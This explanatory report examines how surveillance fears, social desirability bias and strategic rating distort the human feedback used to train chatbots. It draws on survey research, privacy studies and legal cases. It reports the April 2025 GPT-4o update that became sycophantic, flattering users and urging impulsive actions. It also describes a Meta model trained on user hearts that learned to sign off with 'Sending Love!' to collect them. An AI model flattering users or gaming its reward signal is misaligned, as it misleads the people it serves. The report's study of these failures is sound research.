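# How surveillance fears and strategic behaviour distort the human feedback that trains AI

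## What is human feedback, and what can make it dishonest?

Human feedback consists of the ratings, comparisons, comments and recorded behaviour that companies use to train or evaluate their AI models. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT depend on it. A language model that has only had its first training, on a huge store of text, can continue almost any passage, but it has no particular tendency to answer a question helpfully or safely. Nobody has found a formula for helpfulness that a computer could maximise directly, so developers show people the model's answers, record which ones they favour, and adjust the model to produce more like them. This procedure is commonly called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

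RLHF treats every rating as an honest opinion. But a rater who suspects that an employer reads the answers, or a user who hopes that a thumbs-down will bring shorter replies, may give a rating that differs from their real opinion. Survey researchers have studied such behaviour for decades, and researchers who work on recommender systems (the software that picks the next song or video) have taken it up more recently. There are few direct measurements of it in chatbot training data, so it matters where each finding comes from.

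### How a judgment becomes a training signal

OpenAI's InstructGPT is the template for today's chatbots. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company hired about 40 contractors using a screening test. The contractors first wrote good answers for the model to imitate, then ranked between four and nine of the model's own answers to the same prompt. Each ranking produced between six and 36 pairs of answers to compare. OpenAI used the pairs from some 33,000 prompts to train a reward model, a separate network that predicts how highly people would rate an answer. Finally, the language model answered new prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm adjusted the language model to produce higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point.

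These contractors followed detailed instructions rather than their own tastes. They asked the researchers questions in a shared chat room and had to guess what the author of each prompt had wanted. OpenAI asked them to prioritise helpfulness to the user when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. An honest paid rating is therefore a sincere attempt to apply someone else's criteria, and a rater can be dishonest without lying about their own preferences.

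Users of the finished product also supply feedback, through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons or by choosing between two answers side by side. Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that some companies use these choices only to compare versions of a model, not to train it. Many developers also replace part of the human data with judgments made by other AI models. Outsiders do not know the balance between the two in the latest systems, which makes it hard to estimate how much dishonest ratings affect a current chatbot.

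Some signals require no rating. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a report on the AI characters that Meta offers in Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, lists the signals the company tried: heart and thumb reactions, written comments, and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes. The last signal is implicit, and users may not know that their choice to continue or stop counts as a judgment.

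To turn comparisons into scores, most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that statisticians devised for paired comparisons in 1952. If answer A has the score s(A) and answer B the score s(B), then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(s(B) − s(A)))

Suppose A scores 1 and B scores 0. The formula gives 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 0.73, so roughly 73 out of 100 raters should pick A. Training runs the calculation backwards. If 73 raters pick A and 27 pick B, the best-fitting gap between the scores is the natural logarithm of 73/27, which is almost exactly 1. Scores of 11 and 10 would fit just as well, because only the difference counts. A real reward model rarely has a hundred votes on one pair. It is a language model that outputs a single number, fitted to many thousands of comparisons at once. It then scores answers that no person has rated, and a bias in the original choices carries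 over into those scores.

### The honesty assumption

Each score in the formula depends only on the prompt and the answer, so it doesn't account for who might be watching, what the rater earns per task, or what the company will do with the result. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the standard interpretation, in which every answer has an underlying strength that people's choices reflect with some noise.

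Random rating errors do limited harm. If raters err equally often in either direction, the gaps between scores shrink but the order of the answers stays the same. Errors do more damage when they consistently favour or penalise one kind of answer. If raters avoid endorsing frank answers about their own government, for example, the reward model can't distinguish their caution from a low opinion of frankness. It gives frank answers low scores, and the chatbot becomes evasive on a subject where people privately wanted candour. These false votes would be hard to detect because raters often disagree anyway. Ouyang and colleagues found that OpenAI's screened contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

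Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, split the assumption into three parts: that each person has a preference about the answer, that the rating task captures it, and that combining many ratings recovers the truth where people disagree. They mainly question the first part, arguing that the preference may not exist. Dishonesty is a failure of the second, because the person has a preference but the rating does not convey it.

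### Silence and misreports

The 73-to-27 example also shows two ways distortion gets into the data. If ten of A's supporters click B because A looks risky to endorse, the count becomes 63 to 37 and the fitted gap falls from 1 to about 0.53. Those ten clicks are misreports, meaning ratings that differ from what people would say if the answer had no consequences for them. If everybody who answers is truthful but 27 of A's 73 supporters skip the question, the count is 46 to 27 and the gap is again about 0.53. This is selective silence, where some people or topics never enter the data and those that remain are unrepresentative. One false vote distorts the result more than one missing vote because it takes from one side and adds to the other, but it also leaves a record that somebody could later examine.

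Users rarely react to a chatbot's messages. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, found that users of Meta's assistant gave a heart, or "Love" reaction, to roughly 0.1% of its messages, mostly in areas such as companionship and personal writing. Nearly all the other messages presumably got no heart because users were indifferent or had simply moved on, but Meta's training set labelled messages without a heart as negative examples. Han and colleagues report that their reward model sometimes marked down justified refusals, because people seldom reward a chatbot for saying no.

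Rules about data use can also discourage people from giving feedback. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company does not train on its business customers' data by default, and individual users can opt out. But if someone who has opted out rates a response with a thumbs up or down, the company may use the entire conversation for training. A user who knows this rule and has just described an illness or a quarrel with a manager therefore has a reason not to give a rating. The help page provides no evidence on whether people hold back for this reason.

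### Why people misreport

A rater may click B despite thinking A is the better answer. The reasons for this vary a good deal, but the dataset entry is the same in every case.

A rater who prefers answer A may be afraid to choose it if, for example, it criticises a government and the rater cannot tell who will see the log. Researchers use the term "chilling effect" for cases where fear of observation makes people hold back from lawful speech or activity. It leads people to stay silent at least as readily as to give false answers. Raters may also want approval, a milder motive that, like fear, depends on a real or imagined audience. Nobody will punish the rater for choosing A, but a decent person would be expected to choose B. Survey researchers call this social desirability bias.

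Raters behave strategically when they choose a response for its effect on what the model later does. For example, a user might mark down an adequate answer in the hope of training the chatbot to be brief. Experiments on recommender systems have found users behaving strategically. To do so, a rater must believe that ratings have an effect. Malicious raters are also strategic, but they aim to damage the model or turn it against other people, so better service will not stop them. Han and colleagues call user feedback "occasionally adversarial"; they left the adversarial examples in their training set and relied on a separate safety score to limit their effect.

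Raters who are paid per task can earn more by choosing the longer answer, or the one on the left, without reading both. These raters don't care how the model turns out, and the only person they might fear is whoever checks the quality of their work.

One way to tell these motives apart is to ask what would make the rater click A. Believable anonymity might be enough for frightened or embarrassed raters. It wouldn't change the behaviour of strategic users, who would stop only if they learned that the ratings go unused. Hurried contractors would need a different pay scheme. A rater can also have several motives at once, such as a contractor who is both hurried and nervous.

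None of this covers honest error. A rater who prefers broken code because they missed a bug has misjudged the answer but reported that judgment faithfully. Non-attitudes are also different, since the person has no settled view and answers only because the form requires it. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish non-attitudes from preferences constructed on the spot, artifacts of badly designed questions, and genuine preferences. They propose to sort responses into these four categories mainly by consistency, for example by asking the same question twice. Someone who holds a firm view and deliberately reports another fits none of the categories neatly, and may well pass the consistency test, because a determined misreporter can give the same false answer every time.

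### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

There is no sign that anyone was dishonest in the clearest public case of user feedback changing a deployed chatbot. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. On Sunday 27 April, OpenAI responded by changing the model's standing instructions, and the next day it began restoring the earlier version.

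OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that ChatGPT's training combines several reward signals, and that the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. User feedback, the company wrote, "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". OpenAI presents this as an early assessment. The update also changed memory and used fresher data, and the company reports no test that isolates the effect of the thumbs feedback. It is also unclear how new the practice was. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) was surprised that OpenAI appeared to be using this data in this way for the first time, after collecting it for a couple of years. But *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the rollback, describes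 thumbs feedback as a regular part of how the company teaches its models.

All the known evidence suggests that users sincerely liked the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. Before the launch, OpenAI had tried it on a small share of users, who seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response. A New York Times investigation, as relayed in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, found that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns but lost the argument when tests showed that users kept coming back. People do not keep returning to a product to mislead its makers. Users' affection for GPT-4o also lasted. When OpenAI prepared to retire the model permanently in February 2026, users revolted and some began building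 substitutes, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*. This evidence is indirect because those users were losing different versions from the one withdrawn in April 2025, but it is hard to read their reaction as an attempt to manipulate feedback.

OpenAI explained that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A thumbs-up can truthfully record a pleasant moment and still be a poor guide to what serves the person over months, so getting people to rate honestly would not have prevented the April update. But the episode shows that OpenAI trains on these clicks, and that they probably helped change the behaviour of a product that 500 million people were using each week. Clicks made from fear or calculation would enter the training data in the same way.

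### What the laboratories have done since

OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to test for sycophancy before each release. *Egy korszak véget ér*, an October 2026 article from the Hungarian news site PCWPlus, reports that by OpenAI's own measurements, sycophantic replies in targeted tests fell from 14.5% with GPT-4o to under 6% with its successor, GPT-5. The company still used behavioural signals. According to the technology news site The Decoder, which summarised the New York Times investigation, returning users remained a key measure of success.

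Han and colleagues at Meta trained a model directly on predictions of whether users would react with a heart, weighting that signal more heavily in one version than in another. In a live test, the milder version drew 9.7% more hearts than the baseline and the stronger one 28% more, with some drop in helpfulness and safety scores. When the training went too far, the model began signing off with "Bye! Sending Love!", because people often leave a heart when they say goodbye.

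A year later Nie and colleagues judged thumbs ratings and continued conversation unsuitable for this kind of direct training. Users tend to click at the end of a chat, when pleasantries are common, and to reward the final answer rather than a useful clarifying question that came before it. The share of positive clicks also varies so much between activities, such as romantic role-play and image generation, that a reward model can score well by recognising the activity and ignoring the quality of the reply. All of these problems arise with sincere users. Meta now uses the signals only as an additional score when it selects sample answers for the model to learn from. Its main reward comes from paid annotators, whose work it can control more closely.

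As a result, most of the influence goes back to paid raters, who often work through outside vendors and follow written rules. Lambert notes that professional workforces now produce the data for the most popular models, and that who these workers are and how their workplace affects what they report are still open questions in the field.

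## Does fear of being watched change what people tell a chatbot?

Reminders of surveillance make people slightly more guarded online, and some chatbot users say in interviews that they avoid questions that could get them into legal trouble. The effect on ratings is much less certain, because the best experiment covers ordinary internet use, and the surveys and interviews with chatbot users cover what people type, not how they rate the replies.

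What people type still matters for training. If a user never asks about abortion, there is no prompt, answer or thumbs-up from which the model can learn what that user would have wanted.

### How a chilling effect works

In *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication*, Festic, Büchi and colleagues (2026) describe what happens when a news story or a strangely well-aimed advertisement reminds someone that companies and governments record what people do online. The person feels more watched, and then holds back from something legal, such as looking up an illness. The researchers use "dataveillance" to mean the automatic, continuous collection and analysis of digital traces. The person may hold back even if nobody is looking at the traces, as long as they think somebody might be.

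In 1975, the psychologists White and Zimbardo suggested that people censor themselves under surveillance because it singles them out, and people who feel threatened would rather blend in. Some people do the opposite, because a threat to a freedom can make a person more determined to use it. Festic and colleagues found a few such cases, which they call a "warming effect".

This fear of being recorded, which is distinct from social desirability bias, comes and goes. It should be strongest just after a reminder and fade as the person gets on with the task. Researchers can therefore compare how guarded the same person is at different moments, or compare people who receive many reminders with people who receive few, and the two comparisons may give different results.

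### A field experiment with 827 Swiss internet users

Festic and colleagues tested both. In September and October 2023 they sent 19 prompts, one every three days for six weeks, to members of a panel run by the polling company YouGov. They analysed the 827 people who completed at least 12 prompts, a sample that matched German-speaking Swiss internet users in age, gender and education. Participants believed the study was about online news.

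Each prompt contained a notification and a short news article on a sensitive topic, such as online dating or health apps. Each time, participants were randomly assigned a version that mentioned data collection (70% chance) or one that did not (30%). For example, one control article reported a new abortion ban in some US states, while the surveillance version described women deleting their period-tracking apps because of the ban, for fear of how others might use the data. Since everyone saw both kinds, the researchers could compare each person's responses to them.

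After reading, participants said whether they would feel comfortable searching for sensitive information on the same topic. Those who said yes pasted in a link they had found. Participants also rated from 1 to 5 how comfortable they would be sharing an opinion on the topic online. Some topics came with a personal question, such as whether they had been vaccinated against COVID, which they could decline to answer.

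The surveillance versions reduced all three. Comfort with sharing an opinion fell by 0.17 points on the five-point scale. The odds of searching fell by about 13%, and the odds of answering the personal question fell by about 23%. Someone who would otherwise have had a 50% chance of doing each would have a 46.5% chance of searching and a 43.5% chance of answering. These effects are small, as Festic and colleagues note.

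The reminders were weak, though. Participants' sense of being watched averaged 3.77 out of 5 after the surveillance versions and 3.69 after the others. Most of them already felt watched before they read anything, so the experiment measured the effect of one more reminder. A comparison with people who felt unobserved might have shown a much bigger difference. On the other hand, the researchers may have slightly inflated the result by dropping two topics on which the reminder had not raised the sense of surveillance. The abortion article also showed other women taking precautions, and readers may simply have followed their example.

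The comparison between people gave mostly null results. Participants who were randomly shown more surveillance articles over the six weeks were less comfortable searching for information, but not significantly less comfortable sharing opinions or answering personal questions. Festic and colleagues conclude that chilling effects are mainly immediate reactions to a situation, but their data can't rule out a lasting effect. Each prompt had a 70% chance of showing the surveillance version, so most people saw it about 13 times and exposure varied little between them. The estimate for opinion sharing was larger than the within-person estimate, but too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

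Women, older people and people without a university education were less comfortable searching and sharing opinions, whichever version they saw. There was no consistent sign that the reminders affected them more. The gap between women and men on opinion sharing was 0.36 points, about twice the effect of a reminder. If the same holds for chatbot feedback, long-standing differences in who feels free to speak could skew the data more than any single surveillance scandal.

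The experiment's main limit is that it measured stated comfort. Pasting a link and answering a question are real actions, but they took place in a study run by a university that participants said they trusted. Festic and colleagues later held focus groups with 33 of the participants. Those who noticed a difference between their results and their everyday behaviour all said they held back more in everyday life, which suggests the experiment understates the effect. However, people's accounts of their own caution are not very reliable evidence, and nobody in the experiment was using a chatbot.

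### Traffic after the 2013 NSA revelations

Older studies recorded what people did after newspapers began publishing leaked documents about mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA) in June 2013. Penney (2016, summarised by Festic and colleagues) found that traffic to 48 privacy-sensitive Wikipedia articles, which had more than 81 million page views in total, fell significantly after the revelations. Marthews and Tucker (2017) found a similar drop in Google searches for personally and politically sensitive terms across 41 countries.

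These studies have the opposite weakness to the Swiss experiment. They recorded real behaviour by readers who didn't know they were being studied, but the news reached everybody at once, so there was no comparable group that hadn't heard it. Something else that happened in the same months could explain part of the fall.

People do not always say less when they know they may be watched, either. An experiment with 500 Austrian students, also summarised by Festic and colleagues, found that teaching participants about data collection had no significant effect on their behaviour. After Hong Kong's national security law came into force, opponents of the government feared the law more than others did, but they responded by managing their privacy more carefully and were more politically active on Facebook.

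Direct monitoring may have a stronger effect than news about monitoring. *The Risks of the 'Observer Effect' from Being Watched by AI* (Saha, 2025) describes a study of people who knew that researchers were tracking their social media use. Some posted less often, showed less emotion and chose more "appropriate" language. Saha, a computer scientist, warns that chatbot users could react in the same way, but has no chatbot data to support this.

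### What chatbot users believe and what they withhold

Chatbot users do not expect much privacy. Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, surveyed 300 people in the United States who used ChatGPT at least monthly. Most respondents (82%) classed chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. As a group, they considered these conversations more sensitive than emails but less sensitive than text messages and phone calls. Their average agreement that their chats would stay private was 40 on a scale from 0 to 100.

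The survey also included an experiment in which each participant rated the appropriateness of 30 short scenarios where somebody received their ChatGPT conversations. The researchers randomly varied who received the conversations, where, for what purpose and under what safeguards. Ratings did not detectably depend on whether the recipient was a hospital, a government agency or a big technology company, or on whether the purpose was training future AI models or fighting terrorism. Consent, anonymisation and the removal of identifying details had small effects. For instance, failing to tell people about the data collection lowered ratings by about four points out of 100. Participants disliked most of the scenarios whatever the details, and the average rating was 38.

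These answers describe attitudes towards data sharing, but Tran and colleagues did not ask what people had decided not to type. Their sample also had a higher proportion of men, Democrats and graduates than the US population. *From Awareness to Practice* (Gumusel, Yan and Otenen, 2026) found similar attitudes among 267 US chatbot users, recruited largely through social media and personal contacts. Few had read the privacy policies, and most were uncomfortable sharing personal data.

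Interviews provide more direct evidence that people withhold information from chatbots. In *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI*, Kaleva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who had asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health. Fifteen had deliberately left out information such as names, ages or symptoms. One wanted to ask Microsoft's Copilot about miscarriage but decided not to because she did not want to share that information. Another asked about period cramps only from a separate account, in a private browser window and through a VPN, which hides the user's location.

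Abortion was the topic that worried participants most. Six participants in states that ban it said they would avoid asking a chatbot about it, mainly because of the legal risk, and only two had asked or would ask. In states where abortion is legal, five would ask and four would not. Kaleva and colleagues chose their participants for variety, so these numbers don't measure how common such avoidance is. They do show that some people avoid the topic, and that this avoidance is more pronounced where users have more to fear.

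Holding back also changes the conversations people do have. One participant who kept her questions vague noticed that she got general information in return. If she rated such a reply, her rating would be sincere, but the developer would only learn what she thought of a vague answer to a vague question. She might have wanted a different answer to the question she had in mind.

### Who can read a conversation

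Some of these fears are well founded. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) compared the privacy policies of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek in force in February 2026. All five companies reserved the right to have people read users' conversations. Only Google's Gemini warned users about this in the chat window. Google could keep a reviewed conversation for up to three years after the user deleted it.

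The police can also obtain conversations, sometimes from the company. OpenAI scans chats for signs of danger and passes suspicious ones to human reviewers, who report the user if they see an imminent and credible threat to others. *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court* (Waldvogel and De Vynck, 2026) describes a Florida man who repeatedly told ChatGPT that he planned to murder his ex-girlfriend. OpenAI contacted the FBI, police arrested him in May 2026, and he pleaded guilty in August. Government demands are also growing, and OpenAI disclosed data from more than 80 accounts in the second half of 2025. That is over four times as many as a year earlier, but a tiny number for a service with hundreds of millions of users. Often the police don't need the company's help, because suspects let them search their phones.

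Most warrants concern a known suspect, but a reverse-prompt warrant requires a company to identify anyone who typed a particular prompt. IAPP's *The Battle Over Your Chatbot Logs* reports that investigators have served the first one on OpenAI. Such warrants could make people much less willing to speak freely to a chatbot, because a person could come under suspicion merely for asking a question.

In February 2026 a federal judge in New York, Jed Rakoff, ruled that Bradley Heppner, a financial executive under investigation for fraud, could not keep his conversations with Claude from prosecutors. Greenberg Traurig's *Think Before You Chat* (2026) recounts that the conversations filled about 31 documents and covered his defence strategy and the charges he expected. By April some US lawyers were warning clients not to treat chatbots as confidants, according to Reuters' *Your Chats Can Be Used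 Against You Warn AI Lawyers* (2026). Clients who follow that advice will deliberately, and reasonably, tell chatbots less.

Courts can also order a company to hand over conversations from people with no connection to a case. In December 2025 a federal court in Manhattan ordered OpenAI to give 20 million ChatGPT conversations to its opponents in a copyright dispute. Christakis (2026), in the second part of *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, reports that within three months the demand grew to 108 million conversations, with identifying details removed.

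US law probably prevents an employer or another private opponent from using a civil subpoena to get the content of someone's chats from the AI company, as Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* explains, but they can ask for the user's own devices. In a Michigan case that Waldvogel and De Vynck describe, a tyre salesman's former employer searched his devices and found that he had asked ChatGPT whether Yahoo could recover a deleted email. The employer used the exchange to argue that he had tampered with evidence. The two reporters found only 12 court cases from the past two years that cited chatbot logs, but the number of investigations that involve them is probably higher, since lawyers and police do not present all their evidence in court.

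Companies can remove most of these risks by making it impossible for themselves to read users' conversations. In May 2026 Meta launched a WhatsApp mode that processes chats with its AI inside hardware that Meta can't access. People might speak more freely there, but Meta presumably can't train on those conversations because it can't read them.

### Why many people confide in chatbots anyway

A good deal of evidence suggests that fear of being watched does not generally stop people from telling chatbots private things. In Tran and colleagues' survey, 47% of participants had discussed health or wellness with ChatGPT, 35% their personal finances and 27% their mental health, though participants mostly doubted that their chats would stay private. Tran and colleagues also review work in which researchers found health conditions, email addresses and even passport numbers in large public collections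 of chatbot logs.

*Disclose with Care* (Li, Xiao and Li, 2026) reviews earlier research in which participants disclosed more sensitive information to a computer than to a human interviewer, apparently because a computer doesn't seem to judge them. In the paper's own experiment, a chatbot interviewed 188 people about using AI in job interviews, and many gave more identifying detail than the questions required. Some participants knew in advance that they could edit their transcripts afterwards. When an AI tool pointed out the names, dates and places, they removed many of them. Without the tool, some added further personal details. The experiment had no human interviewer for comparison, and people who volunteer for a research interview expect somebody to read it. Even so, their behaviour seems to show little fear of being watched.

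Fifteen of the 18 participants in Kaleva and colleagues' study also felt comfortable or neutral about asking a chatbot about reproductive health in general, and 11 had disclosed personal information. One had described her symptoms to Gemini during an abortion at home. Several valued the chatbot for being compassionate and non-judgmental, and some found that its follow-up questions led them to share more.

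Forgetfulness may explain part of this. Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, watched ten computer science students carry out tasks such as drafting emails in a copy of the ChatGPT interface, using material that contained addresses, social security numbers and other personal details. The students concentrated on the work and showed little concern for privacy until the researchers added a panel that flagged sensitive details before each message was sent. They then began to protect information, sometimes including details the panel had not flagged. The study was small and used invented data, but as in the Swiss study, people became more careful when something reminded them to be.

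Christakis argues that because users can't tell how private a conversation is, they overshare when the chatbot feels safe and censor themselves when they have doubts. This explanation is plausible but hard to test, because it fits both outcomes and doesn't predict which users will fall silent or on what subjects.

There is stronger evidence that people disclose sensitive information to chatbots than that they withhold it, partly because logs show the questions people asked but not the ones they dropped. Someone who talks freely to ChatGPT about a bad knee may never mention a drinking problem, and a survey that records "health" as a topic will count that person as open. Broad avoidance of sensitive subjects looks unlikely. People seem much more likely to keep quiet about a few subjects where a record could do serious harm, such as abortion in a state that bans it, though the evidence for this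 comes mainly from a handful of interviews.

### From conversations to ratings

None of these studies measured whether fear of being watched changes how often people rate a chatbot's answers or which answers they favour. Any claim about ratings is therefore an extrapolation from what people say they would do or from what they type.

Fear of being watched may affect ratings less than it affects what people tell a chatbot. A person who has already told a chatbot about an illness gives away little more by clicking thumbs-up. At OpenAI, the click does override a user's opt-out from training, and Christakis found the same rule at xAI, the maker of Grok. But the rule can only deter people who know about it. xAI explains it on a help page rather than beside the opt-out setting, and in a British study that Christakis cites, 76% of chatbot users lacked a basic understanding of the privacy risks.

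Other ratings reveal more about the user. A user who chooses between a frank and a cautious answer about a politician is expressing a political opinion, and the Swiss participants became less willing to share opinions after being reminded of surveillance. Paid raters mostly judge conversations that other people started, so they reveal less about their private lives, but they know that someone may check their answers.

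A hypothetical example shows how a small reluctance to rate could skew feedback. Suppose a chatbot has 10,000 conversations, 1,000 of them about sensitive topics. If users rate 2% of all conversations, the company receives 20 ratings on sensitive topics and 180 on everything else. Now suppose nervousness lowers the rating rate for sensitive conversations to 1%. The company then receives 10 ratings on sensitive topics and still 180 on the rest, so the sensitive share falls from 10% to about 5%. The total drops only from 200 to 190, which the company could easily overlook.

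If users also avoid half of the sensitive conversations, 500 remain. At a rating rate of 1%, those 500 produce five ratings, or just under 3% of the total. The company could notice the lower rating rate by comparing topics in its logs, but it would have no record of the 500 conversations users avoided.

Losing ratings distorts the feedback most when the people who stop rating would have rated differently from the rest. Suppose the original 20 ratings of frank answers were 12 thumbs up and eight down. If half of each group stops rating, six thumbs up and four down remain, and most ratings still favour frankness. But the people who like a frank answer about abortion may have the most reason to hide their interest in the topic. If eight of them and two of the critics stop rating, four thumbs up and six down remain. The company could count each remaining rating twice, a simple form of reweighting,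 to bring sensitive topics back to 10% of the total. It would then have eight thumbs up and 12 down, and would still conclude that most users dislike frank answers.

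## Do raters give the answer they think is expected of them?

Raters probably shift some judgments towards what others would approve of, especially on politics and on what counts as harmful. The evidence comes mainly from opinion surveys, where researchers have compared what people tell an interviewer with official records or with answers given more privately. The bias is typically smaller than ten percentage points, and on several subjects, including racial prejudice, it is close to zero. None of these surveys involved AI, so their figures apply to chatbot feedback only by analogy. Paid raters, unlike survey respondents, also have a financial reason to give the expected answer, because their income can depend on it.

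### What makes a question sensitive

People overstate how often they vote. In the first American National Election Study, in 1952, 74% of respondents said they had voted, but official turnout was 63%. People also understate their drug use. *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) cites a review in which 30 to 70% of people with clinically confirmed drug use underreported it.

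According to Blair and colleagues, respondents distort their answer to a question only under four conditions. A respondent must have in mind someone whose reaction matters, believe that this person can learn or guess the answer, believe that this person prefers a particular answer, and expect a different answer to bring some harm, such as embarrassment, a fine or a beating. The person whose reaction matters can even be the respondent, who may not want to admit something privately.

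This theory covers fear of the authorities as well as the wish for approval, so the three political scientists prefer the broader term "sensitivity bias". Their figures therefore mix social desirability bias with the fear of being watched.

The sensitive part of a subject can be narrow. After Kenya's 2007 election, people were about as willing to tell an interviewer that a politician had given them money as to reveal it through a more private method. But far fewer would tell the interviewer that the money had influenced their vote.

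The most obvious audience for a person's answers is the interviewer, and in randomised experiments answers have shifted with the interviewer's race, gender and apparent religiosity. For *Asking Sensitive Questions* (1996), Tourangeau and Smith surveyed more than 300 adults in Cook County, Illinois, about their sex lives. Some answered an interviewer's questions, while others entered their answers into a computer themselves. Men usually report more partners than women do, which is suspicious because each heterosexual pairing should add one partner to both totals. This gap tended to narrow when people answered on their own.

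In their 2007 review, *Sensitive questions in surveys*, Tourangeau and Yan also found that misreporting on sensitive topics is common, but depends largely on whether the person has anything embarrassing to report and how the survey is designed. If that carries over to AI feedback, a company can get more honest ratings from the same people by changing how it asks.

Replacing a human interviewer with software does not always remove the pressure to give a socially acceptable answer, and a conversational manner seems to bring a little of it back. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a paper on AI interviewers, cites an experiment in which respondents disclosed more personal information to more conversational chatbots, but also showed slightly more social desirability bias.

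### How large the bias is

Few survey answers can be checked against official records, and answers about opinions almost never can. Blair and colleagues therefore compared direct questions with list experiments, in which respondents say how many statements on a list apply to them but not which ones. They collected 264 comparisons from 92 papers, covering work up to the end of 2017. In the table, a positive number means more people claimed the attitude or behaviour when asked directly, and a negative number means fewer did.

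| Subject | Expected distortion | Average bias, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for an authoritarian regime | Overstating | +14 | +7 to +21 |
| Criticism of an authoritarian regime | Understating | −8 | −16 to 0 |
| Vote buying | Understating | −8 | −13 to −4 |
| Voting in an election | Overstating | +7 | −1 to +14 |
| Racial prejudice | Understating | +4 | −2 to +9 |
| Religious prejudice | Understating | −1 | −7 to +4 |
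| Prejudice about sexual orientation | Understating | −1 | −8 to +6 |

Respondents admitted to slightly more racial prejudice when asked directly than under the list method, though the difference could be chance. This goes against most people's expectations, and Blair and colleagues write that they were "frankly quite surprised". People may be more open about their prejudices than researchers assume, since in some circles such views are something to show off. The list method may also conceal too little, because it cannot hide an answer from the person giving it. Someone who refuses to think of themselves as racist will deny prejudice under both methods, and the comparison will show no bias.

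The list experiments suggest that the sensitivity of the question explains only a small part of the false claims of having voted. Many people may misremember whether they voted in a particular election. A wrong answer on a respectable subject is therefore weak evidence of a wish to impress, and so is a rater's approval of a respectable but mistaken chatbot answer.

Results also vary widely around the averages. A new study of support for an authoritarian regime could plausibly find anything from 14 points of understatement to 42 points of overstatement. Several researchers told Blair and colleagues that they had found no effect and never published. The collection may therefore contain too many large effects, although Blair and colleagues consider the overall influence of unpublished studies hard to predict.

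A modest bias can reverse the majority when raters are closely divided. If 54 of 100 raters privately prefer a frank answer but eight of them choose the cautious one, the recorded vote is 54 to 46 for the cautious answer, and the reward model learns to favour it.

### Rating a computer to its face

Students give kinder answers when their teacher asks whether a lesson was good than when a stranger asks. In 1994, Clifford Nass and colleagues tested whether people are similarly polite to computers. This matters for chatbots because users rate an answer in the same window where the chatbot gave it.

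Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the experiment using the original scripts. A computer showed each participant 20 facts about American culture, then gave a 12-question test. It showed everyone a score of eight correct answers and praise for its own teaching, so that the polite response was obvious. Participants then rated the computer on adjectives such as "competent" and "friendly", some on the same machine and others on an identical one in the next room.

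In the original study, students who answered on the same machine gave an average score of 5.6 out of ten, while those who answered in the next room gave 4.5. The same-machine group's answers were also more uniform, which Nass and colleagues took as a sign of white lies. But each group contained only ten students. When Heyselaar tested 132 people at a Dutch university in 2022, both groups averaged 5.7. FORRT's *Are People Polite to Computers?*, an entry in an online atlas of repeated studies, reports that an earlier attempt to find the effect with robots had also failed.

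Heyselaar suggests that people treat a machine as a social partner only while it is new, but also raises another possibility. People now assume that computers share data, so the participants in the next room may have thought the first machine would receive their ratings, and been polite too. The scores fit this explanation, since both groups were as generous as the original students who answered on the same machine. But ratings by Dutch students in 2022 and American students three decades earlier are hard to compare.

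*Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs*, a study of how people talk to chatbots, assumes that users will treat them socially because they are newer than desktop computers and far better at conversation. Evidence on how people address AI gives this assumption little support. Of the 250,000 conversations that *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) classifies by tone, 81.5% were blunt, meaning that the user gave bare commands, and 5.6% were polite. *No Universal Courtesy* (2026) summarises an experiment with 1,684 people in which politeness faded faster in sessions with an AI than with another person, though a human-like avatar slowed the decline.

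These are measurements of tone, and someone who never types "please" might still hesitate to click thumbs-down. Researchers could cheaply repeat Nass's experiment with a chatbot by asking half the users to rate the conversation in the chat window and the other half to rate it on a separate site run by somebody else.

If users are polite to chatbots, the effect on their feedback would depend on the type of feedback. Politeness that favours every answer equally does not affect a choice between two answers. Thumbs ratings are more vulnerable. If people find it harder to be rude to a warm reply than to a curt one, the warm reply gets fewer thumbs-down ratings, whatever its quality. The avatar result makes this plausible but does not demonstrate it.

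### Which ratings are most exposed

The four conditions from survey research give a rough way to sort rating tasks. A contractor who works under a named account knows that a reviewer may check the answers, has read the company's guidelines and could lose the job. If the question also has an answer the company seems to want, all four conditions are present.

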